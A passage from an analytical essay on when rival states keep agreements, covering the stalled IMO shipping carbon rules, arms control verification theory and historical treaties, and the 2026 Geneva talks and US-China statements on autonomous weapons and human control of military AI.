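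Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. China, which had backed the draft in April, voted for the delay, and Greece abstained.

The margin was so narrow that American pressure probably changed the result, but some governments had reasons of their own, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, which sell oil. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some shipowners who had invested heavily in vessels powered by liquefied natural gas sided with the opponents.

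The draft survived for most of the next year. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) described it as largely intact in early September, despite efforts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it. In late November a working group met for five days without agreeing on a text. Several delegations now argued that MARPOL gave the IMO no power to impose compulsory payments. Ship & Bunker also cited reports that the United States would accept rules starting in 2029 if they did not include a carbon tax.

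The IMO's environment committee opened its session in London on 30 November 2026, and the session took up the day reserved for the adoption vote. IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez said that conditions had changed since April 2025, with wars disrupting oil supplies. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reported that by 3 December members were preparing to continue negotiations in 2027 on a revised proposal. It would reopen the fuel targets, change the two-tier system of charges, and delay the start of the rules from 2027 to 2029. The committee still had to approve this outcome at its closing session on 4 December.

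### Cost, fuel and American support

When an input becomes more expensive, the cost of the product rises by roughly the input's share of that cost multiplied by the input's proportional price increase. If a refrigerant makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator and becomes ten times as expensive, the refrigerator costs 9 per cent more to make. If fuel makes up 40 per cent of the cost of running a ship and becomes three times as expensive, running the ship costs 80 per cent more. These shares are illustrative, but they show why shipowners care more about fuel than refrigerator makers cared about CFCs. Shoppers would notice little, since freight is a small part of the price of most goods, but exporters of heavy, cheap cargoes such as iron ore and grain would notice more.

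Substitutes for fuel oil exist, as substitutes for CFCs did in 1980. Shipyards have built vessels that run on methanol, and engine makers have developed ammonia engines. But the clean versions of these fuels are scarce and cost several times as much as fuel oil, and ports would need new tanks and safety equipment to supply them. Shipowners hesitate to order ships for a fuel they may not be able to buy, and without those orders, fuel producers hesitate to build plants. A firm global rule could help with this, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes, but it would have to work on a far larger scale. The oil producers who would lose sales also have less reason than DuPont had to expect to lead the new market.

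The two cases differ most in the position of the United States. It was among the ozone treaty's strongest supporters in 1987, because its companies wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, but in 2025 it threatened to punish countries that voted for the carbon rules for shipping.

To see the effect of such a threat in the ten-country example, suppose one country stays out for good and imposes a penalty of 4 on each country that joins. The gain from joining falls from 2k − 11 to 2k − 15, so a country gains from joining only if all eight other countries join too. If the penalty exceeds 5, no country ever gains from joining. Countries can enforce the IMO's rules through port access, much as the Montreal Protocol used a trade ban, but a country with a large enough market can use the same kind of pressure against the rules.

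Many shipping companies still want a global rule. Before the London meeting, 107 industry organisations asked governments to agree on a workable one, because the alternative is a different charge in each region. The European Union's carbon market has covered ships calling at its ports since 2024. American chemical companies similarly feared separate rules from their own government in 1986.

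## When agreements between rivals hold

The shogun could limit guns on his own, but most of the other limits described so far needed rivals to agree and then keep their word. The table below leaves out the carbon rules for shipping, which governments have not adopted, and separates chemical from biological weapons because only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors.

| Limit | Who competed | How others checked | How long it held | What ended or weakened it | Where the race went |
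| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firearms in Japan | Shogun and regional lords | Licensed smiths, road guards, hostages | Over two centuries | American warships | It continued abroad |
| White phosphorus matches | Match makers and their governments | Factory inspectors, tests on imports | From 1912 | Slow joiners | Safer matches |
| Battleships | Britain, Japan, United States | Spies, newspapers | 1922 to 1936 | Japan's withdrawal | Cruisers, carriers |
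| Chemical weapons | Most states | Inspectors, since 1997 | Use banned since 1925, with serious breaches | Attackers with little to fear | Flamethrowers, tear gas |
| Biological weapons | Most states | No inspectors | Since 1975 | Secret Soviet programme | Hidden laboratories |
| Nuclear weapons | Superpowers, possible newcomers | Satellites, detectors, inspectors | In parts, since 1963 | Expired and abandoned treaties | Accuracy, multiple warheads |
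| CFCs | Chemical companies and their governments | Trade figures, air samples | Since 1987 | Smuggling, illegal factories | HCFCs, then HFCs |

Secret cheating rarely ended these agreements. It helped to end the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties, New START reached its expiry date, and Perry was not bound by any agreement with the shogun. The biological convention is still in force, even though the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale. Fear of cheating may be a bigger obstacle to agreements than cheating itself, because it can stop governments from signing them.

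The last column is the most relevant to steering technology. Competition nearly always moved somewhere else, and sometimes the limit was meant to move it. Governments wanted match manufacturers to compete over safer matches, for example, whereas the naval treaties led countries to build heavy cruisers, which nobody had intended.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Some of that money bought weapons that only cancelled out a rival's, so both sides could have been better off by agreeing to buy fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a government can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect, which could ease the fear of secret cheating that is usually blamed for the lack of such agreements. The paper tries to explain why governments so often refuse inspections.

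Their model has two governments. One could build a new weapon, and the other would respond with an arms race or an attack. An agreement would save the two sides V between them. In each period, a secret programme costs k and has a chance p of producing the weapon. If it fails, the other side has a chance m of noticing the attempt. G is how much better off the first government would be with the weapon than under punishment. If it values the future almost as much as the present, it will keep the agreement when

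[p + m(1 − p)]V ≥ pG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the other government can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a government that cheats will lose that reward. (In the model, a finished weapon does not stay secret, because its owner wants to bargain with it.) Monitoring therefore has to reach a certain level before an agreement is possible.

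Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as where a base is poorly defended. Let E be what this knowledge would be worth to their own government in a conflict. The agreement must leave that government at least as well off as if it attacked using what it had learned. It must also leave the inspected government at least as well off as if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. There is enough to satisfy both only if

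E + pG − k ≤ V.

With V at 10 and k at 0.3, the two requirements work out as follows:

| Weapon | Chance of success per period (p) | Gain from having it (G) | Lowest acceptable chance of detection (m) | Most that leaked secrets may be worth (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow to build, moderately useful | 0.1 | 40 | 0.30 | 6.3 |
| Faster to build | 0.2 | 40 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| More decisive | 0.1 | 80 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

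These numbers are illustrative, and this version simplifies how leaks affect punishment. They show why a tempting weapon is harder to limit. Inspectors need to see more of the country, while its government can safely let them learn less. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement, however decisive the weapon, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying. In the first section's calculation, a very large prize made any agreement fragile, because there a cheat keeps the prize for at least one full period before anyone notices. Coe and Vaynman instead assume that periods are short and that little arming can happen in one. Their assumption fits battleships, which took years to build, better than it would fit a weapon that a small team could finish in a week.

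The interwar years offer a good test, because the same governments tried to limit ships, armies and aircraft. They could watch one another's shipyards from outside, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown after 1919 that close supervision could work, and France wanted similar supervision in any general agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In 1933 ministers also worried that if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard", France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

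In Iraq in the 1990s, inspections meant to verify disarmament could also expose Saddam Hussein's personal security. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

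Better-designed inspections can check compliance while exposing fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would enter their most secret factories. The final treaty used narrower visits and a sensor at a Soviet factory gate that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

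This evidence is fairly strong because much of it comes from what officials wrote to one another in private. But officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may use the risk of spying as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. The theory is also better at explaining how agreements begin than how they end. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 naval treaty, even though its battleships were as easy to count as when the treaty was signed.

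Governments also have to decide how certain they need to be that a rival is complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that this is partly a political choice. In the 1963 test ban talks, neither side's figure for yearly inspections came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban could always describe a way to hide a test, and supporters could always reply that it would be difficult and risky. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers but did not determine which one was right.

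### Telling weapons from ordinary goods

Daley also uses a theory of dual-use technology that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual use" is of little help in judging whether governments can limit one. Vaynman and Volpe look at how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

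| Military and civilian versions | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos: easiest to limit | Warships: possible with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: possible with close inspection | Biotechnology, satellites: hardest to limit |

Inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant to learn what it is making, but they are easier to accept because a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because its equipment looks much the same whatever it makes, and a visit may also expose a company's trade secrets in the rest of the building.

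Efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed for similar reasons. When the superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The Americans refused. By the 1980s both countries' armed forces relied on satellites for many tasks, and American officials thought inspecting them would reveal too much.

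The theory also offers a second explanation for the missile agreements, which is that missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets from the same kinds of pads as its missiles, but by 1972 most of its long-range missiles were in underground silos. Coe and Vaynman think a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, while a similar one succeeded in 1972, because satellites had improved. Both changes probably helped, but they happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

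Chemical weapons are a partial exception. The chemical industry supplies almost every other industry, yet its companies helped design the inspections and won the right to protect their trade secrets. CFCs were in millions of ordinary products, but governments could monitor them by sampling the air.

Governments may also reject a limit that would be easy to check. The superpowers could have limited missile tests, but they preferred to have more accurate missiles. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth allow for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) by separating whether governments want a limit from whether it is feasible. Whether they want one depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horror or the instability it causes. A limit is feasible if governments can agree on a clear line, comply with it and check on one another, and if enough of them take part.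 These conditions fit most of the cases, but it is hard to judge a weapon's military value without looking at whether governments gave it up. The number of countries also mattered less for CFCs than expected, because the threat of a trade ban gave countries more reason to join as others did.

### What soldiers can do on their own

The laws of war allow a broader test of when rivals keep agreements than a handful of treaties does. In *Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo (2006) assembled data on twentieth-century wars between states. Each entry records how one side treated another on one of nine issues. Morrow and Jo scored compliance on several dimensions, took account of the quality of the evidence, and combined the results into a single measure.

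*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) reports that states have generally obeyed the rules on chemical weapons and generally broken those on attacking civilians, while their record on prisoners is mixed. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) finds that compliance is lower where individuals have more scope to break the rules. A government decides whether to use gas, but any frightened or angry soldier can shoot a prisoner. The other side may not know whether the killing was ordered, and may retaliate either way.

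The economic cases also suggest that a limit is probably easier to keep if only a government or a large company can break it. DuPont could not secretly go on making CFCs, but garages and small foam makers could use illegal ones. American states struggled to enforce child labour laws, which any mill owner could break.

Morrow also finds that two enemies comply more when both have ratified the relevant treaty, because each is then more likely to respond in kind to the other's conduct. Morrow and Jo suggest that a treaty helps by making clear what counts as a violation. This fits the restraint over gas in Europe during the Second World War, when commanders treated isolated incidents as accidents. Italy used gas in Ethiopia even though both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, but this is consistent with Morrow's explanation because Ethiopia had no gas with which to retaliate. Other countries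 can sometimes punish violations when the victim cannot. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that governments are more likely to spare civilians if they expect other countries to punish them for attacks. Assad could count on Russia to shield him from much of that punishment.

Democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, but ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. This doesn't prove that treaties restrain democracies. Morrow treats ratification as a signal that a democracy intends to comply, so some might have followed the same rules without a treaty. Chilton notes in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* that the results of studies of real wars conflict. He used a survey experiment instead, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to comply too.

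### Early rules and late rules

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) explains why governments have difficulty regulating a technology whether they act early or wait. When a technology is new, nobody knows how useful or dangerous it will become, and countries differ in their capacity to develop it, so they struggle to agree on strong rules. Later they know more, but industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology. Governments can then make existing rules stricter but find it difficult to change what the rules cover.

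Nuclear technology mostly fits this pattern. The plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority failed in 1946, when there were no nuclear power stations to protect and only one country had the bomb. By 1968 governments could agree on inspections, but they let countries keep control of their enrichment plants, and nobody has since managed to change that.

CFCs and matches fit this pattern less well. Manufacturers had sold both for decades, yet governments ended production. In both cases an alternative let established companies stay in business, which suggests that entrenched interests are a weaker barrier when they can profit from the change. Shipowners and oil companies do not yet have such an alternative to fuel oil.

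Bans agreed before a weapon's first use are rare. Project Ploughshares names the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as the major exception, and finds that weaker agreements came before all six of the treaties it examines. The 1899 ban on gas shells was one of these weaker agreements. But looking back from successful treaties leaves out weak agreements that never led to stronger ones, which makes gradual progress seem more reliable than it is.

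Political change can also make an agreement possible at any stage of a technology's life. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals accept close monitoring when they are unsure about each other. A government certain that its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement, and one that fully trusts its rival does not need inspectors. Gorbachev's rise gave the Americans reason to doubt their old assumptions, and Reagan's troubles at home gave the Soviets reason to doubt theirs. But political change can destroy an agreement, as when opponents of the naval limits gained control of Japan's navy.

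### Whether they would have done it anyway

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised the most serious objection to this kind of evidence in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments keep most of their treaties, but perhaps only because they sign treaties that require little more than they already planned to do.

Suppose ten countries agree to have no more than 100 missiles each. Eight never wanted more than 80. The other two break the limit and build the 150 each had always planned. Compliance is 80 per cent, but the treaty has not prevented any missiles. Its effect is the difference between what each country did and what it would have done without the treaty, and nobody can observe the latter. Downs and his colleagues argue that a treaty that requires more also creates a greater temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. High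 compliance with undemanding treaties is therefore weak evidence that countries would comply with demanding ones.

Jana von Stein found a similar problem in 2005 when she studied countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. These countries already differed from those that had not made the promise, and once she accounted for this, the promise had much less effect than earlier research had suggested.

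The same objection applies to some of the historical cases. Most of the match convention's first signatories already had a ban, many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb, and the United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the convention against them. Governments can also have motives other than restraint. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how they have used agreements to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

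What happened under the battleship treaties is harder to explain by other causes. Three governments gave up ships they had planned or begun, and all three started building again as soon as the limits ended. They would probably have cancelled some of those ships anyway to save money, and Japan was more threatening by 1937. But neither fact easily explains why all three stopped for so long and then resumed so abruptly.

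The ozone treaty is probably the best counterexample. DuPont resumed its search for substitutes only during the negotiations, and members later agreed to much deeper cuts than the first ones. China also probably wouldn't have closed its illegal CFC-11 plants so quickly without the treaty.

The agreement on intermediate-range missiles is also evidence against the objection, though weaker evidence. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and might have withdrawn some missiles on his own. But without the agreement, he would have had less reason to destroy more missiles than the Americans did, or to let American inspectors live outside a Soviet factory.

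Other critics think that real enemies cannot make demanding agreements. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order, so their aims cannot be reconciled. Coe and Vaynman would reply that good monitoring makes a rival's intentions less important, because cheating would be caught in time. The missile treaty supports their view, since it removed weapons that the Soviet Union had recently deployed and valued.

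But detecting a violation helps only if somebody responds to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In 2014 American officials publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty, but the United States did not leave it until 2019. That delay supports the argument, although leaving earlier would also have freed Russia to deploy the banned missiles openly sooner.

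### The trouble with famous cases

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. The cases in the table are a small and unusual part of that total. Historians have written at length about the Washington conference because it produced a dramatic agreement between great powers and because a war followed. A little-known agreement on a disputed border might be more typical.

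Failed talks leave fewer traces than treaties do, and a weapon that nobody tried to build may leave none. Ancient buildings can disappear from the record too. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas describes wooden towers, taller than almost anything in Rome, that people built near modern Peshawar in the second century CE. Lightning eventually burned them down, so anyone judging ancient builders by their ruins would overlook them. The record of agreements may likewise omit both failed talks and restraint that worked quietly, so studying famous cases could make agreements look either easier or harder than they are.

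The cases also influenced one another. The Geneva ban on gas grew out of the Washington conference, and the same few great powers were involved in many of the cases. Several helpful conditions were usually present at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one mattered. The ozone treaty, for example, had a trade ban, a fund for poorer countries and companies that could sell the replacements.

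In the list below, "well" means that at least three cases agree, for a reason that makes sense in advance. "Weakly" means that there are fewer than three cases or that the cases conflict.

| An agreement is more likely to hold if | Support | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals can discover a serious breach before it pays | Well | The ban on biological weapons survives without this |
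| Checking does not expose more valuable secrets | Well, for weapons | Officials may use secrecy as an excuse |
| Producers can switch to something nearly as profitable | Well, for commercial goods | CFC makers had few substitutes ready in 1987 |
| Countries able to wreck the agreement want it to succeed | Well | Their support can disappear with a change of government |
| Staying out costs more than joining | Weakly | Ozone treaty members never had to impose their trade ban |
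| Only governments or large companies can break it | Weakly | Syria's government used gas repeatedly |
| Members can quickly extend it to substitutes | Weakly | Only the ozone treaty tested this properly |
| Political change makes rivals reconsider each other | Weakly | It also helped to end the naval limits |

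## Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than for any other military use of AI. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they agreed to work on an "instrument" for two more years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike. A person switches it on, and its software then compares what the sensors detect with a stored description of the target. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses the target and fires. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

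The US Department of Defense has used a similar definition since 2012. It covers some old weapons. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy, a drone designed decades ago, searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Hardly any government wants to ban a gun that only shoots at missiles, so a treaty needs a further test, such as whether the weapon attacks people or how large an area it searches.

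Governments tend to prefer definitions that leave out their own weapons. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could teach itself to do things its users did not expect. A weapon that can be switched off would apparently fall outside this ban, and few commanders would want a weapon that cannot be. China can therefore support a ban with little effect on its own programmes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified this problem in treaties that require only what governments already planned to do.

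### The Geneva talks and the General Assembly

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. They have not restricted the use of any weapon since the mid-1990s. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new weapons law in 30 years, but this leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

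In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to such weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

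Most supporters of a treaty now favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban those whose effects users can't predict and those that target people. For the others, it has suggested limits on what kinds of target they can attack, and on where and for how long they can operate. This approach avoids the need for a single definition of what is forbidden, but there is still disagreement about where to draw the line between the tiers.

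Supporters have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions aren't binding, even on the countries that vote for them. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, states voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024, and 156 to 5 in 2025, when the United States switched to voting against. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Support was about the same as in 2023, although the first resolution had asked for little more than a report.

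In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to begin negotiating one before his deadline.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

To prepare for the conference, an expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument. At the group's September session, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

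The conference began on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia wanted to restrict the European Union and non-governmental organisations.

Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, followed the drafting through the final night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's main provisions were in brackets, which mark disagreement. The majority then offered a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were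 gone by 3:30.

Under the final text, an expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold thinks the text gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards one. Both readings are fair, but the same consensus rule will apply when the group reports, so persuading Russia and the United States matters more for supporters of a treaty than improving the draft.

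### What governments and campaigners want

Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора* (2026) reports that Russia also accused the European Union of politicising the talks. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately wasted time, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

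The United States largely wants each country to set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It has also argued for years that better sensors and guidance could reduce civilian deaths. A precise autonomous weapon might kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell, but this supports regulating such weapons carefully and is compatible with banning the least predictable ones.

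China said it supported or would accept a new protocol. India voted against the 2023 resolution because it wanted the subject kept within the CCW, and it considers a binding treaty premature. India has hostile neighbours with large armies, and in the CCW it can block any rule it dislikes.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. In October they joined a 50-state call for a strict negotiating mandate, but the Guardian's report on the conference listed them among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The two countries may have softened their position during the week of the conference, or they may have been willing to negotiate a treaty without much wanting one.

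The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The UN human rights office doubts that autonomous weapons can make these judgements, and it is unclear whom a court should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon gets one wrong. The office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban those weapons and any others that people cannot meaningfully control.

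### Jamming and speed

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable. Jamming the radio link to a remotely piloted drone can make it miss or crash, but jamming no longer helps over the last few hundred metres if software can follow the target. Pilots are also scarce, and RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Ukrainian manufacturers still expect a person to decide on strikes.

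Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables instead of by radio. Both sides in Ukraine have flown many such drones since 2024. A person stays in control, but the cable can snag and limits how far the drone can fly, so these drones are only a partial substitute for autonomy.

In the Middle East, AI has mainly helped armies find targets faster. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul* cites the Guardian's report that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. A system that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if the officer looks at the recommendation only briefly.

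Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working an eight-hour shift. A rich country could afford that, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets in advance. The pressure to skip a review is greater when a target is moving or an enemy is attacking faster than people can respond. If one side removes the human check to save a minute, the other has a reason to do the same.

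It is unclear how widely autonomous weapons have been used. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say armed drones have attacked independently in a few places. Armies have not deployed such drones widely, but that could change soon. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

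### Why outsiders can't check the software

The same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, so satellite images don't show the difference. An inspector who read the code would learn how the drone recognises targets, which would help an enemy fool it, and the owner could install different code after the inspector left. Autonomous weapons therefore belong in the hardest category to regulate in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, with technologies that are hard to tell apart from permitted ones and that armies use almost everywhere.

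Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping an agreement, [p + m(1 − p)]V ≥ pG − k, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A country with armed drones might need only a software update, so p, the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, would be close to 1. The condition then becomes

V ≥ G − k.

If a country can make the weapon with a software update, the chance of detection (m) doesn't matter, because the country has the weapon before anybody can catch it. For illustration, if an agreement saves the two sides 10 (V) and cheating costs 0.3 (k), perfect inspectors could protect one on a slowly built weapon (p = 0.1) as long as having the weapon is worth no more than 103 (G). With a software update, the agreement fails if the weapon is worth more than 10.3. Reliable autonomy takes more work than one update, but much of that work looks the same as work to make a piloted drone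 fly better.

Battlefield evidence may not help much either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any had killed someone that way. Wreckage may show that a drone was capable of choosing its own target, but usually only the drone's owner has the records that would show whether a person approved the attack.

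### Declarations on military AI

Some governments have tried to agree on good practice without a treaty. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries later endorsed. Under the declaration, which bans no weapons, countries should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

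A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support from the great powers. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a fuller document in Seoul the next year, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

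### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China have agreed on the narrower principle that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The statement is a political promise with no inspectors or penalties. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI in the warning systems a president might rely on to make that decision. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a machine's false alarm would still be in control in the sense the statement requires.

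Two years later, on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen as part of a wider dialogue on AI. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

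The first rule covers every military decision and would prohibit a drone that chooses a single truck to destroy, while the second covers only major actions and would probably allow it. Neither rule defines "involved", so a commander who launches a thousand autonomous drones could count as involved just by launching them.

No written statement recorded the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The peace declaration that Trump and Xi made with Vladimir Putin that day does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,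 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

On the evidence so far, the Shenzhen understanding contains no commitment that either side could accuse the other of breaking. That same week, American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion but still declined to support a binding treaty. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the race for AI, but Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A government that believes this has a strong reason to interpret "major" narrowly.

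### Whether a norm is forming

A norm is probably forming against letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. Nobody can verify compliance, but a government would gain little by breaking the norm. Leaders don't want to give up such an important decision, and a machine that acted on a false alarm could bring about their own country's destruction. Like the ban on biological weapons, the norm relies more on a lack of temptation than on inspection. But Russia has not joined the American and Chinese statement, and a government would feel more pressure to automate the decision if it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they could respond.

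There is much less sign of a norm for ordinary combat. Of the four conditions with the best historical support, autonomous weapons fail three: rivals can't discover a breach in time, checking would expose valuable secrets, and two of the countries best able to wreck an agreement oppose a binding one. They partly meet the fourth, because armies can use piloted drones instead, at least where jamming is light or a control cable can reach. Governments still talk as though human control matters, and even those that resist a treaty rarely claim a right to dispense with human control. Armies may eventually accept it as a real limit, as some did with gas. However, many officers now want autonomy because it makes fighting easier, whereas most disliked gas for making it harder.

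A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have better prospects than a limit on all autonomous weapons. Militaries can defend ships against missiles without weapons that target people, and the public finds such weapons especially repellent. Verification would remain difficult, but investigators could at least look for a pattern of attacks on people in places where jamming had cut every link to a pilot.

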